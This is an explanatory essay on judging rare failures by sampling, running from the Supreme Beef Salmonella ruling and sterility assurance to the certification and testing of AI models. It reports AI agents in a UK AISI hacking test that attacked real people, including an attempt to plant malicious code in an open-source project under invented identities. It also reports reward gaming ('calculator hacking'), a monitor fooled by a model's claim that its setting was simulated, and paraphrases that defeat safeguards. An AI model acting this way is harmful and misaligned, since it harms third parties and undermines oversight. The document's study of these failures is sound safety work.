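Supreme Beef Processors, a Texas ground beef producer, failed its first set of 53 samples with 25 positives (47 percent) and its second with 11 (20.8 percent). The company tested parallel samples during the second set and reported a rate of 7.5 percent, which would be four positives in 53. If both laboratories tested 53 samples from equally contaminated beef, chance would produce a gap that large about 9 percent of the time. But chance cannot explain the first result, and FSIS expected the third set to fail as well. FSIS moved to withdraw its inspectors in October 1999, and the company sued.

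In its main argument, the company accepted the test results but said that its failure did not show a problem in its plant, because it had bought beef trimmings with more *Salmonella* than other cuts. The USDA replied that a clean plant must match its controls to the meat it buys, and that grinding spreads bacteria from contaminated meat to the rest.

Judge Higginbotham, writing for the Fifth Circuit in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture* (2001), ruled for the company. The USDA relied on a law under which meat is adulterated if prepared in insanitary conditions "whereby it may have been rendered injurious to health". He read "rendered" to mean that the harmful change must happen in the plant. A high *Salmonella* rate in the finished beef could come from poor controls or from trimmings that arrived contaminated, and the USDA admitted that its standard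 measured both. FSIS had not tested the incoming meat, so it had no baseline for judging how much *Salmonella* the plant had added or spread.

The law did not count *Salmonella* in raw meat as injurious, because ordinary cooking kills it. Cross-contamination, which spreads *Salmonella* from one piece to another, therefore could not make the meat injurious either. The result would probably have been different for *E. coli* O157:H7, which the USDA already treated as an adulterant.

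Higginbotham's ruling left open the possibility that regulators could sometimes use tests of finished products as evidence about a plant. He distinguished an earlier case that upheld an FDA rule on heating smoked fish, because that rule required a step inside the plant and did not limit the bacteria in the fish that arrived. His reasoning about the evidence is sound, since a rate measured only at the end of a process cannot show where the defects began. Yet a person who eats the hamburger is equally exposed wherever the contamination began, and the grinder chooses its suppliers. A company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model could make the same defence as the grinder, because its rate of forbidden outputs would reflect the work of both firms.

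The USDA lost the power to close a plant just for failing the standard, but it kept testing. According to Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella*, two failed sets would now lead to an immediate in-depth review of a plant's safety systems. A failing rate became a reason to investigate, and the department had to find another violation before it could close the plant. FSIS later set new standards for poultry, including a maximum of eight positives in 52 samples of chicken parts, and began publishing which plants met them.

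### Salmonella policy up to 2026

These measures did not reduce illness as much as the government wanted. FSIS's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry* reports an average of 15.8 *Salmonella* infections per 100,000 people from 2010 to 2017. The national targets were 6.8 for 2010 and 11.4 for 2020. The figures include infections from every source, so they don't measure how well the poultry standards worked. FSIS nevertheless decided to try limits above which the food itself would be unlawful.

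FSIS began with raw breaded stuffed chicken. These products often look ready to eat in their packaging, so people may undercook them. That weakens the usual argument that cooking removes the danger. Under FSIS's *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2024), these products are adulterated if they contain 1 CFU or more of *Salmonella* per gram. FSIS planned to test the raw chicken before the manufacturer stuffed and breaded it. A company could not use Supreme Beef's defence, because contamination at that level makes the product adulterated wherever the *Salmonella* came from.

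FSIS has not enforced the limit. It had planned to start sampling on 3 November 2025 but postponed this without setting a new date, because it found that its test often gave readings too high. PolicyRisk's *USDA Hits Pause on Chicken Salmonella Tests Over False Alarms* summarises the official notice. A sample with 0.9 CFU per gram had a 75 percent chance of reading 1 or more, and a sample with 0.5 had a 40 percent chance. The producer's risk at half the legal limit is therefore 40 percent, before any sampling error. If the test's errors were equally likely in both directions, the 0.9 sample would fail less than half the time, so the test seems to be biased upwards. FSIS could allow for the bias by acting only on higher readings, but it would then miss more chicken that exceeded the limit.

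Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, called the delay unfounded. According to Beach (2026), in *Consumer Reports wants USDA to release information about Salmonella testing*, the group asked the USDA to publish the department's information on test methods it had previously considered adequate. Without that information, outsiders cannot judge whether the problem justifies the delay.

A broader proposal, published in August 2024, would have set enforceable Salmonella limits for raw chicken and turkey, but FSIS withdrew it on 25 April 2025. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* reports that FSIS had received more than 7,000 comments, including objections to its legal authority and its science. The National Chicken Council, an industry group, said the rule would have raised costs without a meaningful benefit to health, according to IBTimes UK's *Nearly 19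 Million Eggs Recalled Over Salmonella* (2026). Sandra Eskin, who had worked on the proposal at the USDA, called the withdrawal a mistake and feared that illnesses would not fall soon enough.

FSIS then reopened the question of what to measure. For a public meeting in January 2026, it asked for views on standards that would account for the type of *Salmonella*, the number of bacteria, their genes, how often inspectors sample, and how plants divide their output into lots, according to PolicyRisk's *USDA Hosts Salmonella Showdown for Poultry Producers*. Most of these would replace a count of positive samples with a closer measure of danger. Under the present standards, a chicken with a few bacteria of a type that rarely makes people ill counts the same as one with thousands of a dangerous type.

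In June 2026 FSIS announced a voluntary pilot project for raw poultry plants. According to The Poultry Site's *USDA launches Salmonella pilot project for raw poultry plants* (2026), a plant can either add proven control steps or measure *Salmonella* at points throughout slaughter and processing, a practice the industry calls biomapping. Plants that do biomapping may ask to take fewer of the required routine samples. Biomapping could supply the evidence missing in the Supreme Beef case, because measurements along the line can show whether the bacteria arrived with the birds or spread inside the plant.

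## Tolerated rates too low to check by sampling

Makers of injectable drugs rely on process measurements far more heavily than the poultry plants in the FSIS pilot project did. They aim for at most one contaminated unit in a million, and no practical sample could show that they had met that limit. A regulator who tolerated one forbidden AI output in a million would face the same difficulty.

### Three million clean tests for one in a million

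Suppose an inspector tests n independent units and finds no defects. At a true defect rate of p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The inspector can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, every rate that would make a clean sample less than 5 percent likely. The highest remaining rate is the 95 percent upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) traces this zero-failure rule to statistical papers from 1934 and 1983. The bound is 1 percent after 300 clean tests and 0.1 percent after 3,000. A bound of one in a million takes about three million clean tests at 95 percent confidence, or 4.6 million at 99 percent.

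A single defect raises the 95 percent bound to about 4.7/n, so the inspector would then need 4.7 million tests. The rule also often rejects good producers. A system with a true rate of one in two million, half the limit, would complete three million tests without a failure only 22 percent of the time. To pass 95 percent of the time, it would need a rate of about one in 58 million.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the system doesn't change. If a developer updates a model after two million clean tests, the count restarts at zero because those tests were run on the old model.

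The Department of Defense excluded such low rates from MIL-STD-105E. The standard's first clause limits its sampling plans to AQLs of 0.01 percent or higher and describes them as unsuitable where suppliers can achieve defect rates in the parts per million. Even at an AQL of 0.01 percent, the smallest plan tests 1,250 units and accepts a lot only if none of them is defective. That plan would still accept 29 percent of lots with a defect rate of 0.1 percent.

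### How drug makers support a one-in-a-million claim

A common sterility test takes 20 units from a batch and checks whether microbes grow from them. If 1 percent of the batch is contaminated, all 20 units will be clean about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰). If one unit in 1,000 is contaminated, which is 1,000 times the target rate, the batch will pass 98 percent of the time. As the FDA acknowledged in *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010), these tests typically detect "only major errors in the manufacturing process". Some organisms may fail to grow in the laboratory's culture medium. The test also uses up the units, so a manufacturer can't test three million of them and sell the rest.

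Manufacturers therefore calculate a *sterility assurance level*. *Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors* quotes the ISO definition, which is the probability of a single viable microorganism on an item after sterilisation. The target for sterile drugs is one in a million or lower.

For a drug sterilised by steam in its final container, the calculation starts with the *bioburden*, the microbes on the product before sterilisation. The manufacturer counts them and measures their resistance to heat. The D-value is the number of minutes at a given temperature that kills 90 percent of a population. If a unit starts with N₀ microbes, the average number left after t minutes is:

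N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

Suppose each unit starts with 1,000 spores that have a D-value of one minute. An average of one spore per unit survives after three minutes and 0.000001 after nine, so about one unit in a million then contains a survivor. *Microbial Landscape of Pharmaceutical Failures* gives the same example, in which 1,000 spores require a billionfold reduction.

The manufacturer must then use temperature probes and biological indicators, which contain a known number of heat-resistant spores, to show that the steriliser delivers this heat throughout the load. Under FDA's *Parametric Release of Parenteral Drug Products Terminally Sterilized by Moist Heat* (2012), a load fails if the product carries an organism more heat-resistant than the indicator's and the manufacturer lacks the data to calculate how many would survive. The manufacturer also sets limits for critical parameters such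 as time, temperature and pressure, and shows that the container will keep microbes out for as long as the drug is on sale.

During this validation, a laboratory can measure a fall from 1,000 spores to one, and it can find an occasional survivor among 100 units. Nobody observes the one-in-a-million rate directly, so the manufacturer assumes that each further minute kills the same proportion of spores as the minutes before it.

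Radiation sterilisation relies on a large extrapolation of this kind. Under the standard ISO 11137, a manufacturer can irradiate 100 units at a deliberately weak dose that should leave about one in 100 non-sterile. If no more than two are non-sterile, it may go on to set the full dose. *Determination of the Sterilization Dose of Gamma-Ray Irradiation* describes this test for a membrane used in gum surgery. One of the 100 samples was non-sterile, so the researchers used the standard to set a full dose of 17.1 kilograys for a sterility assurance level of one in a million.

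This experiment was a (100, 2) plan in the notation of lot inspection. It would accept the dose 92 percent of the time if the true non-sterile rate were 1 percent, and 12 percent of the time if it were 5 percent. The researchers therefore tested a rate about 10,000 times as high as the one they claimed for the finished product. The rest of the claim depends on the standard's model of how radiation kills microbes.

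Once the FDA has approved this approach for a drug, the manufacturer can release each load based on its process records, without a sterility test. The FDA has accepted this practice, called *parametric release*, for steam-sterilised drugs since 1985. Each load includes a monitor, such as a temperature probe or a biological indicator, to confirm that it went through the cycle. If any critical parameter is outside its limits, the manufacturer must reject the load, even if samples from it pass a sterility test. This rule is sensible because 20 clean units are very weak evidence that a faulty cycle achieved a contamination rate of one in a million.

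The FDA notes that an error of half a degree Celsius changes the calculated killing power by about 10 percent at temperatures near 121°C. In the example above, a 10 percent shortfall would leave about eight contaminated units in a million instead of one. Because manufacturers depend on this calculation, they need accurate instruments and a cycle well beyond the calculated minimum.

The method also requires sterilising the finished product. Some drugs cannot withstand this, so manufacturers sterilise the ingredients and containers separately and assemble them in clean conditions. ISO's definition doesn't cover the assembled product, because no sterilisation step follows assembly.

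### A proposal to certify AI at one failure in a billion

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) take their model from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. They argue that laws such as the EU AI Act require developers to control risk but don't specify how much is acceptable or how to measure it. To fill both gaps, they propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then use a statistical test to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass if that bound was no higher than the authority's limit.

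Separating the two decisions is the best part of the proposal. The authority then has to state publicly how many failures it will accept, as a purchaser does by naming an AQL, and another tester can repeat the test against the same limit.

The test combines two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which Levy helped to develop. RoMA starts with an input that the system classifies correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian. It makes many slightly altered copies and, for each one, records how strongly the system favors the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be mathematically transformed to follow one, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often the wrong answer would win. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. Neither tool needs access to the system's internals.

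Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with automatic emergency braking, in which a neural network must detect pedestrians in time for the car to stop. The authority adopts aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. It divides this allowance among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor, according to how often a car encounters each condition. The developer then tests the network on images altered to mimic each condition and retrains it if it fails.

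They call the example "a structured proof-of-concept" and acknowledge that full validation would require a real deployed system. They report no sample size, failure count or calculated bound, so the example explains the procedure but gives no evidence that any braking system could pass.

The arithmetic suggests that none could. Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance the sample needed to certify one in a billion with 99 percent confidence, but they don't do the calculation. For the average of n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Even if the measured failure rate is zero, t can be no larger than 10⁻⁹. Setting the chance to 1 percent gives:

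n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images per second, testing the number of images that Hoeffding's inequality requires would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure rule requires about 4.6 × 10⁹ images, which would take 77 minutes at the same speed. The difference is so large because Hoeffding's inequality allows for results that vary as widely as possible between 0 and 1, whereas results with very rare failures hardly vary at all. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and may lead developers to abandon some safe systems. At a tolerated failure rate of one in a billion, it would in practice prevent developers from certifying any system.

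A developer could use the zero-failure rule instead and count actual failures. RoMA avoids counting by relying on the normal distribution, but a one-in-a-billion event is six standard deviations from the mean. A few thousand altered images would almost certainly include none that extreme, so a developer could not use them to check whether the distribution still fits there. In one check on altered text, RoMA's estimate was within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. That error is small for a failure rate of about 5 percent, but it is 1.7 million times the proposed limit. Levy and Perl also concede that scores from language models often fail the test for a normal distribution when the alterations are typing errors, which removes the formal guarantee.

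The procedure also starts only with images that the network classifies correctly. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in ordinary photographs, the calculation omits those failures. The procedure excludes deliberate attacks too, which a chatbot's developer could hardly ignore.

Finally, the authority's limit is a rate per hour, while the test measures a rate per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If each image had an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure, the hourly chance would be about one in 9,300, or more than 100,000 times the limit. The true figure would differ because consecutive images look alike and a single misread image may not affect what the car does. Levy and Perl weight each kind of disturbance by how often it occurs but give no method for converting images to hours.

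### Estimating and forecasting rare outputs

Testers who can inspect and alter a language model can estimate how often it produces rare outputs from fewer samples than simple counting would need. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues changed a model's internal activity to make it more likely to give harmful answers. They then sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change, a method called *importance sampling*. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure.

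With 500 samples, the method could estimate a harmful-answer rate of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answers about 95 percent of the time. The method needs a reliable judge of whether answers are harmful and access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is too few to confirm rates far below one in 10,000.

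Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request, so a low rate for that wording is little evidence of a low rate for a paraphrase. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 innocent paraphrases of each request, the harmful-answer rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one model's estimated rate rose from about one in a million for the original wording to 19 percent for the worst paraphrase.

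In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the effect of the worst prompts before anyone used them. They first estimated each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds with the forbidden output. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such scores were. They then extended the line to predict the score of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

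Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1 percent, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 percent. Under the straight-line assumption, each tenfold increase in prompts reduces the size of the logarithm of the worst probability by the same proportion, here a third. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 5 percent, and the worst in a million about 26 percent. A developer could make this forecast from 1,000 prompts, even if the model had refused each one when asked once.

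In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, and were within a factor of ten 86 percent of the time. Their predictions were less accurate for a quantity more like a rate threshold, the chance that at least one of many prompts produces a particular forbidden answer. The typical error was a factor of about 20, even with 1,000 test prompts. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and always drew the test prompts and later prompts from the same source.

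Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, noted that the method assumes that the scores continue along the straight line and that the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test set, the line describes only the others. They tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the chance that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low.

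To remedy this, Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model until its worst failures became easier to predict. For one small model, this cut the squared forecast error on the toxic prompts by a factor of about three. The approach resembles good process design, in which a manufacturer chooses a sterilisation cycle whose results it can predict. But the training needs a large set of prompts like those the model will receive in use, and they have tried it only on models with up to eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

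Forecasts can also be wrong for behavior common enough to count. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast rates of misbehavior by having an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. But for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training objective, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service, such as how tools behaved. They estimated that the lowest rate at which they could detect a new kind of misbehavior was about 0.003 percent, which is still 30 times one in a million.

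### Why AI has no sterilisation cycle yet

A developer can record how much safety training a model received and how its filters were set, much as a drug maker records sterilization time and temperature. These records can support a low failure rate only if the developer knows how much the measures reduce failures. Nobody appears to have shown that a given amount of training reduces forbidden outputs by a known factor across all the prompts a model will receive.

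Schwarzer and Niekum's work shows how large the gap can be. They trained small models to keep a password secret and lowered the highest probability of a leak across their test prompts by about 40 orders of magnitude, far more than any steriliser needs to achieve. This figure covers only the first fragment of a reply, and only attacks like those used in training. When they sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model trained the same way, none leaked the password. Even if those replies were independent, the zero-failure rule would support an upper bound on the leak rate no lower than about 0.04 percent.

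Testing safeguards separately seems to reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a model produces a forbidden output once in 1,000 requests, and a filter misses one forbidden output in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a forbidden output reaches the user once in a million requests. A developer could check each part with about 3,000 failure-free tests instead of testing the whole system three million times.

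Multiplying the rates understates the combined rate if the same prompts defeat both safeguards. If a tenth of the model's forbidden outputs come from disguised requests that also get past the filter, the combined rate is about one in 10,000. This is a concern when the filter is itself a language model. Tan cites Kim and colleagues, who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

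Drug makers can test a steriliser with spores at least as resistant as those on the product. AI developers have no agreed worst-case prompts to test with, since an innocuous rewording can raise a model's failure rate more than a hundred-thousandfold. People also look for prompts that defeat a safeguard and share the ones that work, a problem that sterilisation doesn't have.

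## Units, lots and defects when the product is a model

The zero-failure rule depends on the number of tests, so whoever applies it must first decide what counts as one test. For a chatbot, the unit could be a reply, a conversation or a day of one person's use. For an AI agent, which can work alone for hours on one task, the unit could be anything from one action to the whole run. The same behavior produces a different rate depending on the unit.

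### One set of runs, several rates

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking challenge on simulated computer networks. It left the agents connected to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs and catalogues 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent running Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code.

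Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 percent, but the same events support several other figures.

| Models | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions per hundred runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 122 | 10 (8.2%) | 15.6 |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (20.9%) | 39.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (2.9%) | 5.7 |
| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The percentages count defective runs, and the last column counts defects. A rate per hour would give another figure. One agent spent 34 hours attacking the software project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). If the 122 runs averaged ten hours each and the agents took 50 actions an hour, the 19 unsanctioned actions would come to about 1.6 per hundred hours, or 0.03 percent of all actions. Under a rule that allowed 1 percent, the models would clearly fail if the unit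 were a run but easily pass if it were an action.

The number of defects also depends on how an analyst groups actions. The agent twice replaced its malicious code after people objected to it, and it sent five file transfers to maintainers under false names. An analyst could count each step as a defect or count the whole campaign as one. UK AISI warned that the 19 actions were not separate incidents, since most came from a single line of activity by one agent. Two analysts are more likely to agree on whether a run contained any unsanctioned action than on how many it contained.

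The Hacker News cautioned that the tally of 17 actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol was "a count, not a rate", because the institute had not shown that it tested both models under the same conditions. Dividing by the number of runs gives a rate but doesn't correct for any difference in conditions. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave and their runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten bad runs only about 2 percent of the time. But the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

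### Choosing the unit and the defect

A sensible unit is the smallest stretch of activity in which a judge could recognise the harm. For a racist insult, one reply is enough. For weapon instructions, a conversation works better, since a user can ask for the steps one at a time and never receive a reply that a judge would forbid on its own. A user-day may suit harms that build up with repeated use, such as encouraging somebody's delusion.

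For an agent, the natural unit is the task run, because actions that are innocent by themselves can form an attack together. Most of the attack that UK AISI found consisted of opening an account, posting a comment and sending a file. Even a run may be too small a unit. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and a judge who read each run alone could have missed the connection between runs.

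Suppose each of a chatbot's replies has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being forbidden, and a typical user has three conversations a day of ten replies each. The rate is 0.01 percent per reply, about 0.1 percent per conversation and about 0.3 percent per user-day. If forbidden replies tend to cluster in the same conversations, the rates per conversation and per user-day will be lower. The same chatbot could therefore easily meet, barely meet or fail a threshold of "0.1 percent" that doesn't specify a unit.

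A rule also needs to define how long a unit lasts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up the incident for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, placing eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. One of them, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, often reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the test ended. It delivered malicious code to an outside target in 8 percent of runs, but the figure might have been higher if the runs had been longer.

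In the same experiment, the defect rate depends heavily on what counts as a defect. The models usually moved through five stages, from investigating somebody unconnected with the challenge to trying to deliver malicious code to them. All eight models frequently did the first, so counting it as a defect would give every model a high rate. If only an attempted delivery counted, the rates would be 60 percent for Mythos 5, 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for two others. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the first two stages had no effect outside the challenge, while creating a fake identity did. It is reasonable to draw the line there, because a rule against looking at a public web page would forbid much harmless work. A regulator could still treat attempted delivery as a critical defect with a stricter limit.

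### What makes a lot of AI outputs uniform

UK AISI's 122 runs mix seven models and two simulated networks, so they do not meet the Department of Defense's requirement that the units in a lot be made "under essentially the same conditions". In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. The institute thinks nearly impossible tasks push models to break the rules, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. The 8.2 percent rate therefore depends on how many runs the institute gave each model, and it would have been higher if more runs had gone to Mythos 5.

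For an AI system, similar conditions would mean one version of the model, with one set of instructions, tools and safeguards, answering one population of inputs over a stated period. A change to any of these can alter the rate.

A model's version can change while its name stays the same. A month after UK AISI first tested Claude Mythos Preview, it tested a newer version with the same name. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in three of its ten attempts, the newer version completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. A test certificate that gave only the product's name would leave a buyer unsure which version had passed.

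The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, matters because developers use it to correct faults without retraining. In the system card for Mythos 5, its report on its own tests of the model, Anthropic describes safety issues that it had "largely dealt with by updates to the claude.ai system prompt". A business that builds its own service on the same model and writes its own system prompt may not get that correction, so its outputs belong to a different lot.

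The same goes for safeguards. Anthropic sells one model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026). The institute tested Mythos 5 with its cyber filters off, but Fable 5 normally runs with such filters on, so the 20.9 percent cannot be used as Fable 5's rate.

The population of inputs may matter most. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of the institute's original runs, but it attempted the more serious step of delivering malicious code in 60 percent of the simulated challenges. Those challenges began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have led the model to look for other routes. When Anthropic simulated a similar challenge with no permitted solution, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. These results are compatible because they measure different defects on different inputs, and an ordinary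 user's requests would give another figure.

When a lot has recognisable parts, the Department of Defense allowed inspectors to sample each part in proportion to its size. Proportional sampling works poorly for rare and dangerous requests. If one request in 10,000 concerns weapons, a proportional sample of 3,000 will usually contain none. It is better to treat such requests as a separate lot with its own sample and limit.

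### What an update does to an earlier result

When a developer retrains its model, rewrites the instructions or replaces a filter, later outputs form a new lot. Averaging across the change can hide a breach. Suppose a model has a forbidden-output rate of 0.02 percent for the first 70 days of a quarter, and an update raises the rate to 0.3 percent for the last 20. With steady traffic, the quarterly average is about 0.08 percent. The developer would meet a threshold of 0.1 percent while selling a version whose rate is three times the threshold.

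The old result still has some value as part of the developer's record. A military inspector took smaller samples from a supplier whose last ten lots had passed, and a regulator could accept a smaller test from a developer whose last ten updates had passed. But the military rule also required steady production. A developer that has just retrained its model is more like a factory that has replaced its machinery, so the case for a full test is stronger. A smaller test may be enough for a minor correction to the instructions, but nobody can be sure in advance that a correction is minor.

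### A continuing process instead of a shipment

A lot, such as a shipment of torches, can sit in a warehouse while an inspector decides what to do with it, but a chatbot's replies reach users as soon as it writes them. A regulator who finds too many forbidden replies in a sample therefore can't send back the rest. Outputs from a laboratory test usually never reach a customer. They are useful as evidence about the outputs the same system will produce later, which makes testing a model closer to sampling from a process than from a finite lot.

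The military tables assumed that suppliers made a series of lots in "a stable environment", and the Department of Defense published separate plans, MIL-STD-1235, for continuous production. MIL-STD-105E also covered inspectors who sampled a lot while it was still being assembled. If they reached the rejection number early, they rejected the finished portion of the lot, and somebody had to find and correct the cause before a new lot began. An AI regulator could copy the second half of this rule by restricting a model until its developer corrects the fault, but the developer can't recall outputs people have already read.

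Developers can run a filter on every output before delivery, which resembles inspecting every torch. The rate that matters to the public is then the rate after filtering. The average outgoing quality limit from lot inspection doesn't apply, because it assumes that screening misses nothing. Anthropic checked its monitors against earlier incidents and found that new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. Another type, which reviews the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed an incident in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this.

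Stored conversations are an exception, since last month's logs are a finite lot that will not change. A regulator can sample them to estimate how many forbidden outputs a service produced. This estimate describes past conduct and supports a prediction only if the system and its users stay much the same.

### Two products with the same average

Two models can have the same forbidden-output rate of 0.1 percent but fail in different ways. One might have a 0.1 percent chance of failing on each prompt, while the other always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never fails on the rest. If a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random and sends each one once, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 95 percent for both models. No test that sends each prompt only once could tell them apart.

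The tester can tell the two models apart by repeating a prompt that failed. The first model will almost certainly answer properly on the retry, while the second will fail again. Somebody who keeps asking the first model the same forbidden question will need about 700 attempts for an even chance of an answer. With the second model, anyone who finds a bad prompt can use it every time and share it, but the developer can also block it once it is known. A rate threshold based on the average treats the two models alike. A rule-maker who worries about people sharing prompts that work would need a second limit, on the failure rate of any single prompt. The food regulators' limit on a single subsample of chocolate served a similar purpose.

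### What repeated draws are worth

Sending the same prompt many times is easy, but it can make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts at random and sends each ten times, producing 10,000 outputs. If the outputs were independent, the variance of the measured rate (the square of its standard deviation) would be p(1 − p)/10,000.

Outputs from the same prompt tend to agree. The *within-prompt correlation*, ρ, measures how strongly. It is 0 if two outputs from one prompt agree no more often than outputs from different prompts, and 1 if a prompt always gives the same result. Each output then has a covariance of ρp(1 − p) with each of the other nine from its prompt, which multiplies the variance by 1 + 9ρ. With m draws per prompt, the *effective sample size*, the number of independent outputs that would give the same precision, is:

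effective sample size = total outputs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 outputs estimate the rate as precisely as about 1,800 independent outputs would (10,000/5.5). At a true rate of 1 percent, the standard deviation of the measured rate is 0.23 percentage points instead of 0.10. The table gives the figures for other numbers of draws.

| Draws from each of 1,000 prompts | Total outputs | Effective size if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 1 |
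|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,818 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,980 | 1,000 |

Repeated draws are as good as new prompts when the model fails at random on every prompt (ρ = 0), but add nothing when it always fails on certain prompts (ρ = 1). With 1,000 prompts and a ρ of 0.5, going from 10 draws per prompt to 100 raises the effective sample size by only 9 percent. No number of repeats could raise it above 2,000, whereas 10,000 different prompts would give an effective size of 10,000.

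The effective size describes the precision of a measured rate, but it doesn't give the exact chance of seeing no failures, which also depends on how failure rates vary between prompts. A tester who sees no failures can be cautious and count prompts instead of outputs. However correlated the outputs from each prompt are, the chance that all 1,000 prompts produce no failures is at most (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate p is about 0.3 percent. Treating all 10,000 outputs as independent would give 0.03 percent, which could be ten times too low.

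Published AI tests often include repeats. Anthropic's main behavioral audit of Mythos Preview ran 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, an online summary of part of the model's system card. With two sessions per scenario, the audit would be as informative as about 1,530 independent sessions if ρ were 0.5. In the institute's 100 simulated challenges, one model attempted delivery in 0.3 percent of runs. A rate that low requires nearly 300 runs even if the model made only one attempt, so Järviniemi and colleagues must have repeated the challenges. If they ran each challenge three times and ρ were 0.5, the 300 runs would be equivalent to 150 independent ones.

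The discount is largest when every draw starts from the same place. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic analysed the institute's runs of Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic also replayed the model from one point in a transcript, and that it began the attack on the software project in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Replays are a good way to compare models in that situation, but as evidence about hacking challenges in general they are a sample of one situation, no matter how many times Anthropic ran them.

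### Lowering a rate by adding harmless traffic

Food law forbids companies from blending contaminated chocolate with clean chocolate to bring the average within the limit. An AI developer can get the same result by adding harmless outputs to the denominator. Suppose a chatbot gives a million replies a month and 2,000 of them are forbidden, a rate of 0.2 percent. The developer then adds a translation tool that gives three million replies a month, none of them forbidden. The combined rate is 0.05 percent, which meets a threshold of 0.1 percent, though the public still receives 2,000 forbidden replies a month. A popular new feature would lower the rate in this way even if the developer didn't intend it.

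Anthropic's search for security incidents shows how large the effect can be. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed its models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs. After finding a fourth incident, in a single run outside that group, it widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. It found nothing else as severe.

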